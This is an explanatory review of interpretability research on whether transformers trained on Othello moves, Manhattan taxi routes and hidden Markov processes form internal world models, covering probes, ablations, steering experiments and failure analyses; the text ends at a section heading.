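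Colours are harder to compute. A person would replay the game and update the board after every move, which can take 60 steps in a row, but the network has only eight layers. It also can't start from the board it computed one move earlier, because a layer can use only what lower layers produced at earlier positions, and the finished board appears too high in the network to be used in the same calculation. The network therefore has to work out each board largely from the list of moves, in a few steps that run in parallel.

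Nanda and colleagues found that one of the model's intermediate results is a direction for each square that indicates whether the latest move flipped its disc. When they subtracted this direction for a disc that had just flipped, the model's errors, measured against a board without the flip, fell from 1.69 to 0.49.

In 2024, Jennifer Lin and other student researchers looked for the neurons that do the rest. They concluded that the network probably combines many separate rules, each limited to a small part of the board, and called this a "bag of heuristics". One neuron in the second layer follows this rule:

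If A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, move B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

Suppose white has just played A4. Black is now to move, so white's discs count as "yours". If B4 and C4 were black and D4 was white, the move flips B4 and C4, and the rule correctly labels all three squares "yours". But white may have played A4 only to capture discs on a diagonal, while B4, C4 and D4 were all black. Nothing in that row flips, and the rule is wrong about all three squares because it depends only on whether B4 and C4 are occupied, not on their colours. Other neurons then have to outweigh it. Mitchell recounts that such rules sometimes contradict one another, but together they almost always produce the right board.

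### Neurons that recognise legal moves

After the network has worked out the state of the board, it still has to find the legal moves. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for the neurons that do this by fitting a small decision tree to every neuron. A decision tree predicts a number, here the neuron's activation, through a series of yes-or-no questions such as "Is E2 mine?". Each tree was limited to four questions in a row, about the contents of squares, the last move and the discs it flipped. In layer 5 (the sixth of eight, counting from 0), the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activation (R² above 0.7) for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons respond to a pattern that makes a particular move legal, such as an empty square followed along a diagonal by one of your discs and then one of mine.

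The trees might fit well only because of which positions were sampled, so Singh and colleagues tested them by ablation. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and the other along a row or column. They set the neurons that the trees linked to one pattern to zero, then compared positions where only that pattern was present with control positions where only the other was present. If the trees are right, the model's predictions should get worse mostly in the first group.

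| Effect of the ablation on the move | Linked pattern | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in logit, all 60 squares | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Falls below 1% of its original probability, all 60 squares | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% |
| Same, 48 squares outside the central 4×4 | 7.7% | 0.76% |
| Falls below 10% of its original probability, same 48 squares | 34.4% | 7.9% |

The ablation did more damage where the trees predicted it would, and the difference was largest away from the centre. But even there, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability in about two thirds of cases. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of predicting the same moves. In a separate test, the network's accuracy remained high when they replaced the neurons in whole layers with the outputs of their trees, but dropped sharply when they removed the neurons.

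Nanda and colleagues had already found signs that the network has a second way to find legal moves. From about the thirtieth move, it often had the correct set of legal moves at an earlier layer than it had the complete board. This was true even when they required it to have only the squares that made the moves legal. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so the network may use a simpler rule, such as checking whether a square is surrounded. But it still used its board representation in late positions, where editing that representation reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The board representation is therefore causal but probably not causally complete, in the terms of Li and colleagues' definition of a world model.

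### Whether a bag of heuristics is a world model

Mitchell accepts that the network encodes the board and uses it, but says a world model must also be abstract and efficient to use. An orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, meets this standard because turning one crank moves every planet in its proper relation to the others. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the planets' positions fairly well by piling circles on circles. Mitchell thinks OthelloGPT is more like Ptolemy's system than an orrery if Lin's group is right, because its rules apply to particular squares of one version of the game and could not be adapted to a ten-by-ten board. Mitchell suspects that large language models also rely on collections of such rules, which would explain why they can fail in unfamiliar situations.

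Part of this argument has a good reply. The rules that Lin's group found work through a representation of the board, rather than leading straight from past moves to future ones. Neurons in the early layers write to the directions for "mine" and "yours", and neurons in the later layers use the resulting board state, whichever rule produced it. The editing experiments found a single place where changing one disc alters only the moves that depend on it, and no such place would exist if the network were only a large collection of associations between past and future moves.

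Singh and colleagues provide further support. Their trees worked about as well on the network's representation of the board as on the true board. To look for a second copy of the board, they removed the probe's directions for each square from the activations and trained a new linear probe. Accuracy fell from 99.4 to 33 per cent, which they treat as chance. That figure is puzzling, because always guessing "empty" should be right about half the time on ordinary positions. A linear probe could also miss a non-linear copy. Still, the result suggests that the rules all use the same representation of the board.

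The large number of rules is also weaker evidence than it seems. Across all the lines on the board, 960 different patterns can make one of the 60 playable squares legal, an average of 16 per square. A program can check them with one instruction in a loop, but a transformer cannot loop over the squares within a layer. It has to check them in parallel, so a perfect implementation of the rule for legal moves could consist of hundreds of neurons tied to particular squares. The ten-by-ten board is not a fair test either, because the network has no tokens for the extra squares.

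The reply works less well for the neurons that compute the board. The A4 rule ignores the colours that decide whether anything flips, so it is not a local copy of the rule for flipping discs. Lin's group also found that it did not carry over to other parts of the board. They could not exclude a compact method operating alongside such rules. Singh and colleagues cite later work by Jim Maar that identified more general circuits for passing changes of ownership from move to move, but nobody has yet shown that these circuits account for most of the board computation.

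Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found more order in the board itself than a list of separate facts would have. An ordinary set of probes has 192 unrelated directions, one for each combination of a square and its contents. Their probe has one vector r for each square and one vector f for each of the three possible contents, and it scores each combination as

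score = rᵀ B f

where B is a matrix computed from the activations. It reached 99 per cent accuracy with about 58 per cent as many parameters as the ordinary probes. When they compressed the ordinary probes to the same size by a standard method that ignores squares and colours, accuracy was only 85 per cent.

The vectors for the squares also reflect the layout of the board. About 60 per cent of the vectors closest to a given square's vector belonged to its neighbours on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54 per cent of the variation in how similar their vectors were. This fell to 24 per cent when Lee and colleagues replaced the network's activations with random codes for the same boards. They don't claim that the network itself stores squares and colours separately, so these results are evidence that the representation has structure, but not that the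 network has a compact method for computing it.

Much of the dispute is therefore about what the term "world model" covers. Li and colleagues define it by the state that the activations contain and that state's effect on the output, and Othello-GPT meets this definition. Mitchell's definition also covers how the network arrives at that state. Of Beckmann and Queloz's three tiers, there is good evidence that the network reaches the first two, which are features for individual facts and a record that is updated as the game proceeds. Evidence is lacking for the third, a compact procedure that generates the facts.

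### Several games in one network

If a network represents the board separately from the rules that update it, it should be able to use the same representation for several games. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) tested this in *MetaOthello* by training networks on mixtures of two games, with 20 million sequences from each. In one variant, NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two discs at the ends of a captured line. In DelFlank, captured discs disappear and a player may move next to any disc of their own. Iago is ordinary Othello with the names of the squares scrambled.

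Each network used much the same representation of the board for both of the games it was trained on. For ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip, the probe directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in the early and late layers. Editing the board in one game with the other game's directions worked nearly as well as using its own, even for DelFlank, where the directions were less alike. The directions for Iago had a similarity of only 0.03 with those for Othello, but they were arranged in nearly the same way relative to one another. A single rotation at each layer raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated in the same way.

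A shared board is a problem when the same list of moves is legal in both games but leads to different positions. For NoMidFlip, Chawla and colleagues traced how the network handles this. The MLP in the fourth layer writes a signal on the squares where the two games' boards differ and almost nothing elsewhere. One attention head in the fifth layer passes the signal on, and the MLP in that layer completes the circuit. They then steered this circuit on ambiguous move lists and measured the probability on moves that only one of the two games allows. Ordinary Othello's share of that probability was 48 per cent before steering, and they could raise it to 68 per cent or reduce it to 1 per cent. Steering a different head in the same layer had no effect.

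The network behaved differently with DelFlank. Random DelFlank games soon break the rules of ordinary Othello. Of 20 million, only about 19 would still be legal in both games after ten moves, so tracking both boards would have helped little in training. When a game did remain legal in both, probes read the ordinary board with about 99 per cent accuracy and the DelFlank board with only 67 per cent. The network seems to maintain a second possible board only where the training data make that useful.

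### What sparse autoencoders recovered

Researchers know what the board features should be, so they can also use Othello-GPT to test methods that search for features without labels. In the first such test, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Research Report*, used sparse autoencoders and found only 9 of the 180 features for the contents of the 60 playable squares.

Part of the reason may be that a board fits the method's assumptions poorly. Sparse autoencoders describe each activation with a few dictionary entries, but every square is always in one of three states, so about a third of the 180 features are present in every position. A dictionary limited to a few dozen active entries can't use a separate one for each square. It may do better with entries for common combinations of squares, which a search for single squares would miss.

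Later results depend heavily on the type of autoencoder. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) compared eight types, each with 8,192 entries and roughly 220 active at a time. They scored between 0.46 and 0.94 on a measure of how well the entries reconstruct the board, where 1 is perfect. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders separate combined features better than linear probes do, because probes mainly find whatever helps with classification. That may be true of features nobody has labelled, but the editing experiments show that the probe directions for the contents of the squares affect the network's moves as expected.

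### When the network breaks the rules

An error rate of 0.01 per cent suggests that OthelloGPT almost never makes an illegal move, but it applies only to the network's first choice. Cao and colleagues let the network play whole games by drawing moves at random according to its predicted probabilities. Of 1,000 games, 115 contained at least one illegal move. They also calculated the risk directly from the probabilities, multiplying the chances of a legal move at each step:

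risk by move t = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₜ)

Here p is the total probability the network gives to illegal moves at each step. Averaged over the games that were still legal, the accumulated risk of an illegal move reached 7.1 per cent late in the game. Even the higher figure of 115 games in 1,000 corresponds to an average of about 0.2 per cent per move. Small errors in the probabilities are harmless if one always takes the most probable move, but they add up over a game when moves are sampled.

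The same study examined what happens inside the network when someone inserts an illegal move into a game. A linear probe could tell legal from illegal moves with 89 per cent accuracy, and could often identify the type of violation, such as playing on an occupied square or failing to capture anything. Illegal moves tended to change the activations less than legal ones did. Given one random legal move and one random illegal move, a detector based only on the size of this change picked out the illegal one 68 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. These results are correlational, and Cao and colleagues leave testing whether the network uses any such signal to later work.

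### Random games and expert games

Othello-GPT's success does not depend on one architecture. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral. After training on the full set of random games, all seven made illegal moves less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Models first trained on language often did worse. They also found that the models' final-layer activations could be closely aligned with one another, which they consider stronger evidence for a world model than probe results. But a network prepares its prediction in its final layer, so networks that predict the same legal moves would probably have similar activations there whether or not they had all represented the board.

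When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 3 and 6 per cent. If the increase came only from one-move errors accumulating, the rate would have stayed below 0.2 per cent. Yuan and Søgaard attribute the difference to the difficulty of planning, but making a legal move requires no planning, and the experiment doesn't identify another cause.

The training games matter more than the architecture. On expert games, the models' error rates were between 3 and 14 per cent. The set of expert games is much smaller, at about 140,000 games, but the kind of game also matters. With 20,000 training games of either kind, the models without earlier language training had error rates of 5 to 18 per cent on expert games and 24 to 38 per cent on random ones. Experts play a narrow range of moves, so a network can predict their games fairly well from habits of play before it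 has learned to track the board.

Li's team had seen signs of this difference inside their networks. They edited one square at a time and measured how much each edit reduced the probability of the network's preferred move. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the championship network, many other squares mattered too, which is consistent with it having learned something about strategy.

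A 2024 study led by Keyon Vafa, which Cao and colleagues summarise, found that the championship network's grasp of the board was fragile, as it could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same position. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. This did not happen with the network trained on random games. Cao and colleagues conclude that a network can predict legal moves and encode the board almost perfectly while still relying on memorised statistics. In this case, though, there was some sign of the problem in the probe results, because even the best probe misread 9.4 per cent of the championship network's squares.

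## The taxi model and its map of Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, the study that found the championship Othello network fragile, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the streets of Manhattan as their main example. They trained transformers on taxi routes and concluded from the outputs that the networks were very far from recovering the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, later examined the activations of the best of these networks. They found an accurate map inside it and traced its mistakes to a different cause.

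### Legal turns and an impossible map

Vafa and colleagues took start and end points from records of real taxi rides and constructed routes between them on a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence consists of the origin, the destination, the directions of travel (such as N or SW) and an end token, but not the intersections along the way. The network therefore has to infer the taxi's position from the moves, much as OthelloGPT has to infer the state of the board.

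Each network was trained on one of three sets of routes: shortest paths, shortest paths on maps with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic, or random walks. All the networks did well by the usual standards. Their top prediction was a legal move nearly 100 per cent of the time, and between 96 and 99 per cent of their complete routes were valid. The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97 per cent of new pairs of origin and destination.

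Legal moves can be weak evidence, however. In one variant of Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until all are full. A program that picks a column at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. Two positions can allow the same next move and differ only in what they allow much later. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages, some sequence of moves is legal from one position and not from the other, but that sequence may be long.

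Vafa and colleagues based two tests on this theorem. The compression test uses two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. The network generates 30 continuations of one route, and it fails on that pair if any token in them has a probability of 1 per cent or less after the other route. The distinction test uses routes that end in different states. Precision is the share of the network's distinctions between them that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that the network makes.

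| Training routes | Probe for current intersection | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network could tell different states apart, but in half the pairs of equivalent routes, it treated the two differently. On a version of the compression test limited to the next move, the same network scored 100 per cent. OthelloGPT, trained on random games, scored 0.98 on the full test. Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the arrangement, but its compression score was 0.21. When two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, GPT-4 usually judged at least one further clue differently depending on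 which set it had been given.

They then tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. They generated routes for 6,400 random pairs of origin and destination, and an algorithm traced each route along real streets where it could. Where a move matched no real street, the algorithm added a false one, choosing the endpoint that let it trace the most of the remaining route. The resulting map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. As a control, they took valid routes and altered moves at random, at the same rate as the network's errors. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

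The shortest-path network also did badly when forced to take detours. When a random legal move replaced its choice at 1 per cent of steps, it completed 69 per cent of its routes. It completed 8 per cent with detours at 10 per cent of steps, and none with detours at 50 per cent. The random-walk network was far more robust. With detours at 75 per cent of steps, it completed 74 per cent of routes when the detours were random, and 51 per cent when each detour was the legal move to which it gave the lowest probability.

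MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) reported that the model gave near-perfect directions without an accurate internal map. In Harvard's *Does AI understand?* (2025), Vafa said the model in effect rebuilds its map at every turn, without "any kind of conception of Manhattan".

The tests don't fully support this verdict. An illegal move may come from a false street in the network's map, or from an error in tracking the taxi's position on a correct map. The control with altered routes doesn't rule out the second explanation, because its alterations were random. A tracking error would instead produce moves that are legal somewhere else on the map, and it may last for several moves.

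### A feature for every intersection

Beckmann and colleagues studied the random-walk network, which has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers, and named it TaxiGPT. They looked for its map with a method called difference in means. For each intersection v, they averaged the residual stream over many moments when a taxi was there, which gave a vector c_v. They then subtracted the average over all intersections, c̄:

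u_v = c_v − c̄

The averaging removes most of what differs between rides, such as the destination, and the subtraction removes what all intersections share. The remainder, u_v, is the feature for that intersection. On a new ride, the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations was taken as the taxi's position. At layer 18, this was correct at least 90 per cent of the time for 99.6 per cent of intersections.

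Vafa's team had already read the position with a probe, so the more important question was whether the network uses it. Suppose a taxi is at X, directly south of its destination D, while another intersection T is directly west of D. The right move is N from X but E from T. Beckmann and colleagues "teleported" the taxi by editing the residual stream h at layer 11:

h ← h + αu_T − βu_X

α and β set the strength of the edit, and both were 1.5. In 200 cases of this kind, the network chose the move that leads from T to D 93.0 per cent of the time. It did so 0.0 per cent of the time without the edit, and 8.0 per cent of the time when the edit used features of random intersections instead. The researchers had tuned the strengths on the same 200 cases, but the effect held more widely. Of the 4,202 intersections they could test, 94.0 per cent passed in more than half of their cases.

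The features also contain the legal moves at each intersection. When Beckmann and colleagues applied the logit lens to the average activations for each intersection at layer 31, they recovered the exact set of legal moves for 99.4 per cent of intersections. But a network could represent that N is legal at an intersection without representing where N leads. A map must include where each move leads, so they ran two further tests.

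In the steering test, they replaced the ride so far with average activations, inserted the feature of one intersection, gave the network a move, and checked which intersection's feature grew most. The correct next intersection's feature grew most for 76.6 per cent of 8,934 streets and was among the top five for 93.3 per cent. In the probing test, they trained one linear probe per move to predict the next intersection's feature from the activations on an ordinary ride. The probes were right for 89.2 per cent of predictions on intersections kept out of the training data, compared with 0.03 per cent when the labels were shuffled.

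The steering test comes closer than the probes to showing that the network computes these connections, because the network itself updates the position. But the steering test's score is lower, so the evidence for individual streets is somewhat weaker than the evidence for intersections and legal moves.

### A running position and a compass

TaxiGPT keeps a running estimate of the taxi's position, whereas OthelloGPT has to compute each board largely from the list of moves. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, erasing the record of earlier positions from TaxiGPT's activations reduced the accuracy of reading the current position from 99.8 to 14.8 per cent. Keeping the six most recent positions restored it to 91.7 per cent. Erasing the features for past moves had almost no effect.

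A map and a position determine which moves are legal, but not which of them lead towards the destination. The network tracks the direction of the destination with what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. They sorted moments from many rides into 16 groups by that direction, averaged each group, and fitted a plane in which the angle gives the direction. On new rides, the median error was 18.1 degrees. When they set the compass to a direction of their choice, the taxi followed it over the next 12 moves, also with a median error of 18.1 degrees.

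For destinations 18 to 32 moves away, removing the compass reduced the arrival rate from 94 to 23 per cent, although more than 99 per cent of moves remained legal. Removing a random plane made almost no difference. Another direction in the activations controls how much the taxi wanders. Rides that ended at their destination were on average 3.72 times as long as the shortest path, as expected from a network trained on random walks. Subtracting this direction reduced the figure to 1.26, though slightly fewer rides ended at their destination.

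### How the wrong intersection wins

The routes used to produce the impossible map were much harder than the ones in training. Their origins and destinations were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training, and a taxi that wandered could still be far from its destination late in the ride. When Beckmann and colleagues generated rides of this kind, 8.5 per cent contained an illegal move. Most of the illegal moves (57.4 per cent) came when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. Such moments made up only 5.4 per cent of these harder rides and 0.1 per cent of ordinary ones.

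TaxiGPT stores its intersections in superposition. Beckmann and colleagues measured 4,516 intersection features, and 90 per cent of the variation among them lies in only 244 dimensions. The average angle between a feature and its closest neighbour is 48 degrees. Whenever the network activates the feature for the true intersection, it therefore partly activates others as well. Let w be the strength of the true position signal, c the cosine between the true feature and a wrong one, and n the noise in the direction of the wrong one. Then

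activation of the wrong intersection = c·w + n

and the wrong intersection wins if n is greater than (1 − c)·w. For a close neighbour with a cosine of 0.65, a signal of 500 means that the noise has to exceed 175. If the signal drops to 360, 126 is enough. If it drops to 244, noise of just over 151 is enough even for a more distant feature with a cosine of 0.38. With thousands of candidates, only one of them has to get that much noise.

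On long rides far from the destination, the signal weakens and the noise grows. A wrong intersection can then become the most active one and raise the logits of its own legal moves. If the network picks one of these moves and the taxi's real location has no street in that direction, the move is illegal and the taxi leaves the map. Beckmann and colleagues reproduced this failure by weakening the signal and adding noise when the network had located the taxi correctly, which made it produce illegal moves. They also sorted 1,681 illegal moves on the harder rides by type, and tested each by removing the noise from the position signal.

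| Type of failure | What happens | Share of illegal moves | Illegal probability removed with the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full corruption | The signal is so weak that a nearly unrelated intersection wins | 29% | 63% |
| Fatal slip | An overlapping intersection with different legal moves wins | 25% | 80% |
| Silent slip | The true intersection wins, but others active alongside it promote an illegal move | 24% | 90% |
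| Give-up slip | Late in the ride, a signal to stop appears while the noise is high | 16% | 74% |

Nearly all the remaining 6 per cent were unlucky draws, in which the network gave illegal moves a total probability below 0.001 and the sampling picked one anyway. The researchers chose the thresholds between the types, such as the cosine of 0.2 that separates fatal slips from full corruption. The exact shares therefore matter less than the fact that removing noise helped in all four types.

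To test the whole explanation, they added the feature for the true intersection at layer 11 after every move. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, success with adversarial detours rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent, and the compression score rose from 0.524 to 0.691. This shows that the later layers can use a correct position when they get one, though it isn't a practical fix because someone has to supply the taxi's true position. Even with the edit, more than a quarter of the detour rides and nearly a third of the compression pairs failed, so either the edit was too weak to keep the network's representation of the position correct or something else also goes wrong.

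The position signal changed about as much after a forced move as after one of the network's own, so the detours did not disrupt the network directly. Repeated forcing did harm by pushing the taxi far from its destination along routes that training had made very unlikely.

The compression test had a similar problem. In the 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues examined, the activations gave the correct shared intersection after both routes every time, including in the 94 pairs that failed. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. A pair fails if even one token is unlikely, and thirty continuations of about 85 moves contain some 2,500 tokens, so the score depends heavily on how difficult the rest of the ride is. The score can also be too high, because both routes can lead to the same wrong continuations. Early in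 another network's training, compression was 0.404 when fewer than 2 per cent of rides were free of illegal moves.

The original measurements are still correct. The routes imply an impossible map, and the network continues equivalent routes differently. But for the random-walk network, we can't infer an incoherent map from incoherent routes.

### Why confusing two intersections is often harmless

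TaxiGPT put the taxi at the wrong intersection at about 1.5 per cent of steps on difficult rides, and most of these errors had no visible effect. Beckmann and colleagues explain this by what they call affordance packing. An intersection's affordances are its legal next moves, and Manhattan has 104 different sets of them. For 91 per cent of intersections, the intersection's feature is more similar to the average for its own set than to the average for any other. Two intersections whose features overlap strongly therefore tend to allow the same moves, even if they are in different parts of the city.

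Suppose the taxi is at an intersection where it can go only north or east, and the network mistakes it for another with the same two legal moves. Any move that is legal at the wrong intersection is then also legal at the true one. The two intersections typically shared all their legal moves when the network recovered from the error, but only a third of them when the error was fatal. A harmless error leaves the network time to correct itself using its record of earlier positions, and in 68 per cent of cases it had the right intersection again within five moves.

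Vafa and colleagues had found a related tendency in the paper that included the planetary orbits, and had treated it as a defect. Their Othello networks generalised more by the set of legal next moves than by the board position. TaxiGPT shows that a network can group states this way and still represent each one separately.

It is less clear whether training produces the packing because it protects against slips. Beckmann and colleagues trained a smaller network and examined it at intervals. After 5,000 of 300,000 updates, its features gave the right set of legal moves for 99 per cent of intersections, but it could reliably identify only 40 per cent of the intersections. The network seems to learn groups of intersections with the same legal moves first and to separate their members later, so the packing could be left over from that early stage. Beckmann and colleagues suggest that training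 also preserves the packing because of the protection it offers, but they did not test this separately.

### Networks trained on shortest paths

The reanalysis supports a more favorable assessment of only the networks trained on random walks. The two trained on shortest paths did badly on almost all the same measurements except compass direction.

| Measurement | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
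|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections decoded with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where teleportation usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Next intersection found by the street probes | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections with the exact set of legal moves | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Error when steering by the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Difficult rides without an illegal move | 71.7% | 74.7% | 91.5% |
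| Adversarial detours completed | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

The activations contain much of the information about position, despite the 12.7 per cent in the top row. In a separate test on the shortest-path network, a trained linear probe identified the intersection correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for difference in means. But teleportation worked in only about a fifth of cases with the probe's directions, and in about a third with difference in means. Nobody has found a form of this information that the network's moves reliably depend on.

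The kind of route in the training data seems to matter more than the amount of data, probably because shortest paths, like expert Othello games, are narrow enough to predict from common patterns. The network trained on noisy shortest paths processed about 8.4 billion tokens, counting repetitions, compared with about 4.7 billion for the random-walk network. Yet the network with one of the poorest maps was the best at the useful task of finding true shortest paths. It found them almost every time unless it was forced off them.

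*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast in networks trained on four-by-four grids. The locations in each grid had new random names, so the network had to build a map from the walk it had just received. One network learned to continue random walks, and others learned to give the shortest path between two locations after a walk through the grid. Baumgartner and colleagues erased the list of past directions at successive layers to find out when the networks stopped needing it.

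The random-walk network could not complete loops of four to twelve moves when the directions were erased early, but it did so perfectly when they were erased at layer 8 of 12. By then it had moved the information into its representation of position. The shortest-path networks relied on the directions to some extent at every layer. Training one of them further on random walks helped it with unfamiliar grids but did not change this dependence. The shortest-path networks also learned only from the answers and never had to predict the walk itself, so the difference could come from that as well as from the kind of route. In its late layers, the random-walk network also grouped locations by their available moves, much as TaxiGPT does.

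### Training a network to predict its own next state

If the data determine so much, a change in the training objective might also help. An ordinary transformer can look back at any earlier token, so nothing forces it to keep a complete summary of the present state at every step. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add a second task that rewards such a summary. A small extra network p receives the transformer's final-layer vector h at step t and the next token x, and predicts the transformer's next vector:

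ĥₜ₊₁ = p(hₜ, xₜ₊₁)

Training penalises the gap between this prediction and the actual next vector, along with any difference in the token probabilities that the two vectors give. The model still trains on ordinary next-token prediction, and it doesn't need the extra network once training ends. If both kinds of prediction were perfect, hₜ would have to contain everything in the history that matters for the future. One could get the probabilities for the next token from hₜ, choose a token, compute the next vector, and repeat without looking at the history again.

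Teoh and colleagues trained smaller networks on the same random walks, making six passes through the data instead of the one that Vafa's team made. With random detours at three quarters of steps, next-latent prediction raised the share of valid routes from 85 to 95 per cent. It also raised the compression score from 0.65 to 0.71. A network trained to predict several tokens ahead also produced 95 per cent valid routes with detours, but its compression score was 0.64.

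Beckmann and colleagues also examined these networks and found that next-latent prediction raised the accuracy of the street probes from 81.9 to 94.8 per cent, which makes sense because the streets determine which state follows a move. It also reduced the rate of slips on difficult rides from 0.56 to 0.24 per cent of steps. Its effect on the routes was smaller. The share of difficult rides without an illegal move was 91.5 per cent for the original large network, 96.7 per cent for the small one with ordinary training, and 97.3 per cent with next-latent prediction. Most of the improvement over the large network therefore came without next-latent prediction, perhaps from the longer training.

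The network trained with next-latent prediction slips less than its ordinary counterpart, even though its features overlap more, with an average angle of 42 degrees to the nearest neighbour instead of 47. Overlap makes slips possible, but how often they happen must also depend on the strength of the signal and the amount of noise.

### From world models to world modelling

Beckmann and colleagues use the term "mechanistic indicators of world modelling" for measurements like those in the table above. They propose that researchers ask how well a network represents its environment, keeps track of its situation and uses both to act, instead of asking whether it has a world model. Beckmann and Queloz had already argued against yes-or-no debates about whether language models understand.

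A single verdict on whether each taxi network has a world model would hide why its routes go wrong. A bad route can come from missing streets, a lost position or a faulty compass, and each needs a different fix. The shortest-path networks have a working compass but a very poor map, so they probably need different routes to learn from. TaxiGPT has a good map but loses its place on long rides, so training it on more long rides might be enough.

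A drawback of the proposal is that almost any competent network will do well on some indicator, so the claim that a network does some world modelling could hardly be false. The older question can still be useful if we specify which states it is about. Under Li and colleagues' definition, TaxiGPT has a causal world model of the taxi's current intersection, though not a causally complete one, because the choice of move also depends on the compass.

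Beckmann and colleagues go further and suggest that TaxiGPT meets the philosophical conditions of correspondence and use, citing the street tests for correspondence and teleportation for use. But Williams's requirement of causal sensitivity concerns relations among internal states, and teleportation only shows that the network uses the feature of one intersection at a time. The street steering test is better evidence, because in it the network moves from one feature to the next along a real street. The intersection features also reflect the city's layout, predicting latitude and longitude with an R² of 0.988, but Beckmann and colleagues did not show that the network uses this spatial information.

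Choosing the indicators also requires judgement. Between updates 30,000 and 300,000 of the smaller network's training, its top-five score on the street steering test fell from 59 to 32 per cent, while the accuracy of the street probes rose from 72 to 83 per cent. Beckmann and colleagues prefer the probes, partly because their rising accuracy matches the network's improving performance. They may be right that the steering test becomes too artificial, since it supplies only one past position. But an indicator chosen because it agrees with behaviour is weaker evidence when the relation between behaviour and mechanism is in dispute. All these indicators also require the true map, and nobody has an equivalent for most of what a language model discusses.

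In the orbit paper, Vafa and colleagues justified testing behaviour instead of mechanisms by saying that a network's internal mechanisms may not reflect how it behaves on new data. TaxiGPT partly supports this. Its features reliably identify 99.6 per cent of intersections, and those of the smaller random-walk network 99.7 per cent, but TaxiGPT completed 63 per cent of adversarial detours and the smaller network 77 per cent. The rate of slips does reflect this difference, at 1.52 per cent of steps for TaxiGPT and 0.56 per cent for the smaller network. But Beckmann and colleagues had to measure that rate on difficult rides, so they needed to know which rides would be difficult before they could look inside the networks for the cause.

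## Networks trained on processes with hidden states

A list of Othello moves determines the board exactly, and a list of turns determines where the taxi is. In most sequences, the past only makes some hidden states more likely than others, so a good predictor has to track their probabilities. Mathematicians worked out how to calculate these probabilities decades before transformers existed, and researchers have used that theory to predict what a network should contain before looking inside it.

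### Belief states

A hidden Markov process is always in one of several hidden states. At each step it emits a symbol, then stays in that state or moves to another. The probabilities for the symbol and for the next state each depend only on the current state. An observer sees the symbols but not the states. A belief state is the list of probabilities that an ideal observer, who knows the rules of the process, assigns to the hidden states after seeing the symbols so far.

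Suppose a process has two states, A and B, and keeps its state with probability 0.9 at each step. It emits the symbol 0 with probability 0.8 in A and 0.3 in B, and otherwise emits 1. The observer starts at 50/50 and sees a 0. By Bayes' rule, the belief in A becomes

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.727

The process may then have switched states, so the belief that it is now in A is 0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.1 = 0.682. The table continues the calculation for a second 0 and then a 1.

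| Symbol seen | Belief in A before it | After the symbol | Once the state may have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.727 | 0.682 |
| 0 | 0.682 | 0.851 | 0.781 |
| 1 | 0.781 | 0.505 | 0.504 |

After the two 0s, the observer expects another 0 with probability 0.781 × 0.8 + 0.219 × 0.3 = 0.69. If the 1 had come first, the final belief would have been 0.685 instead of 0.504, so the belief depends on the order of the symbols as well as their counts.

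The same rule works for any number of states. Let b be the row of beliefs, and let Tₓ be a matrix whose entries give the probability of emitting symbol x and moving from one state to another. In the example, the entry for emitting 0 and staying in A is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The new belief is

b′ = b Tₓ / (sum of the entries of b Tₓ)

### A fractal predicted in advance

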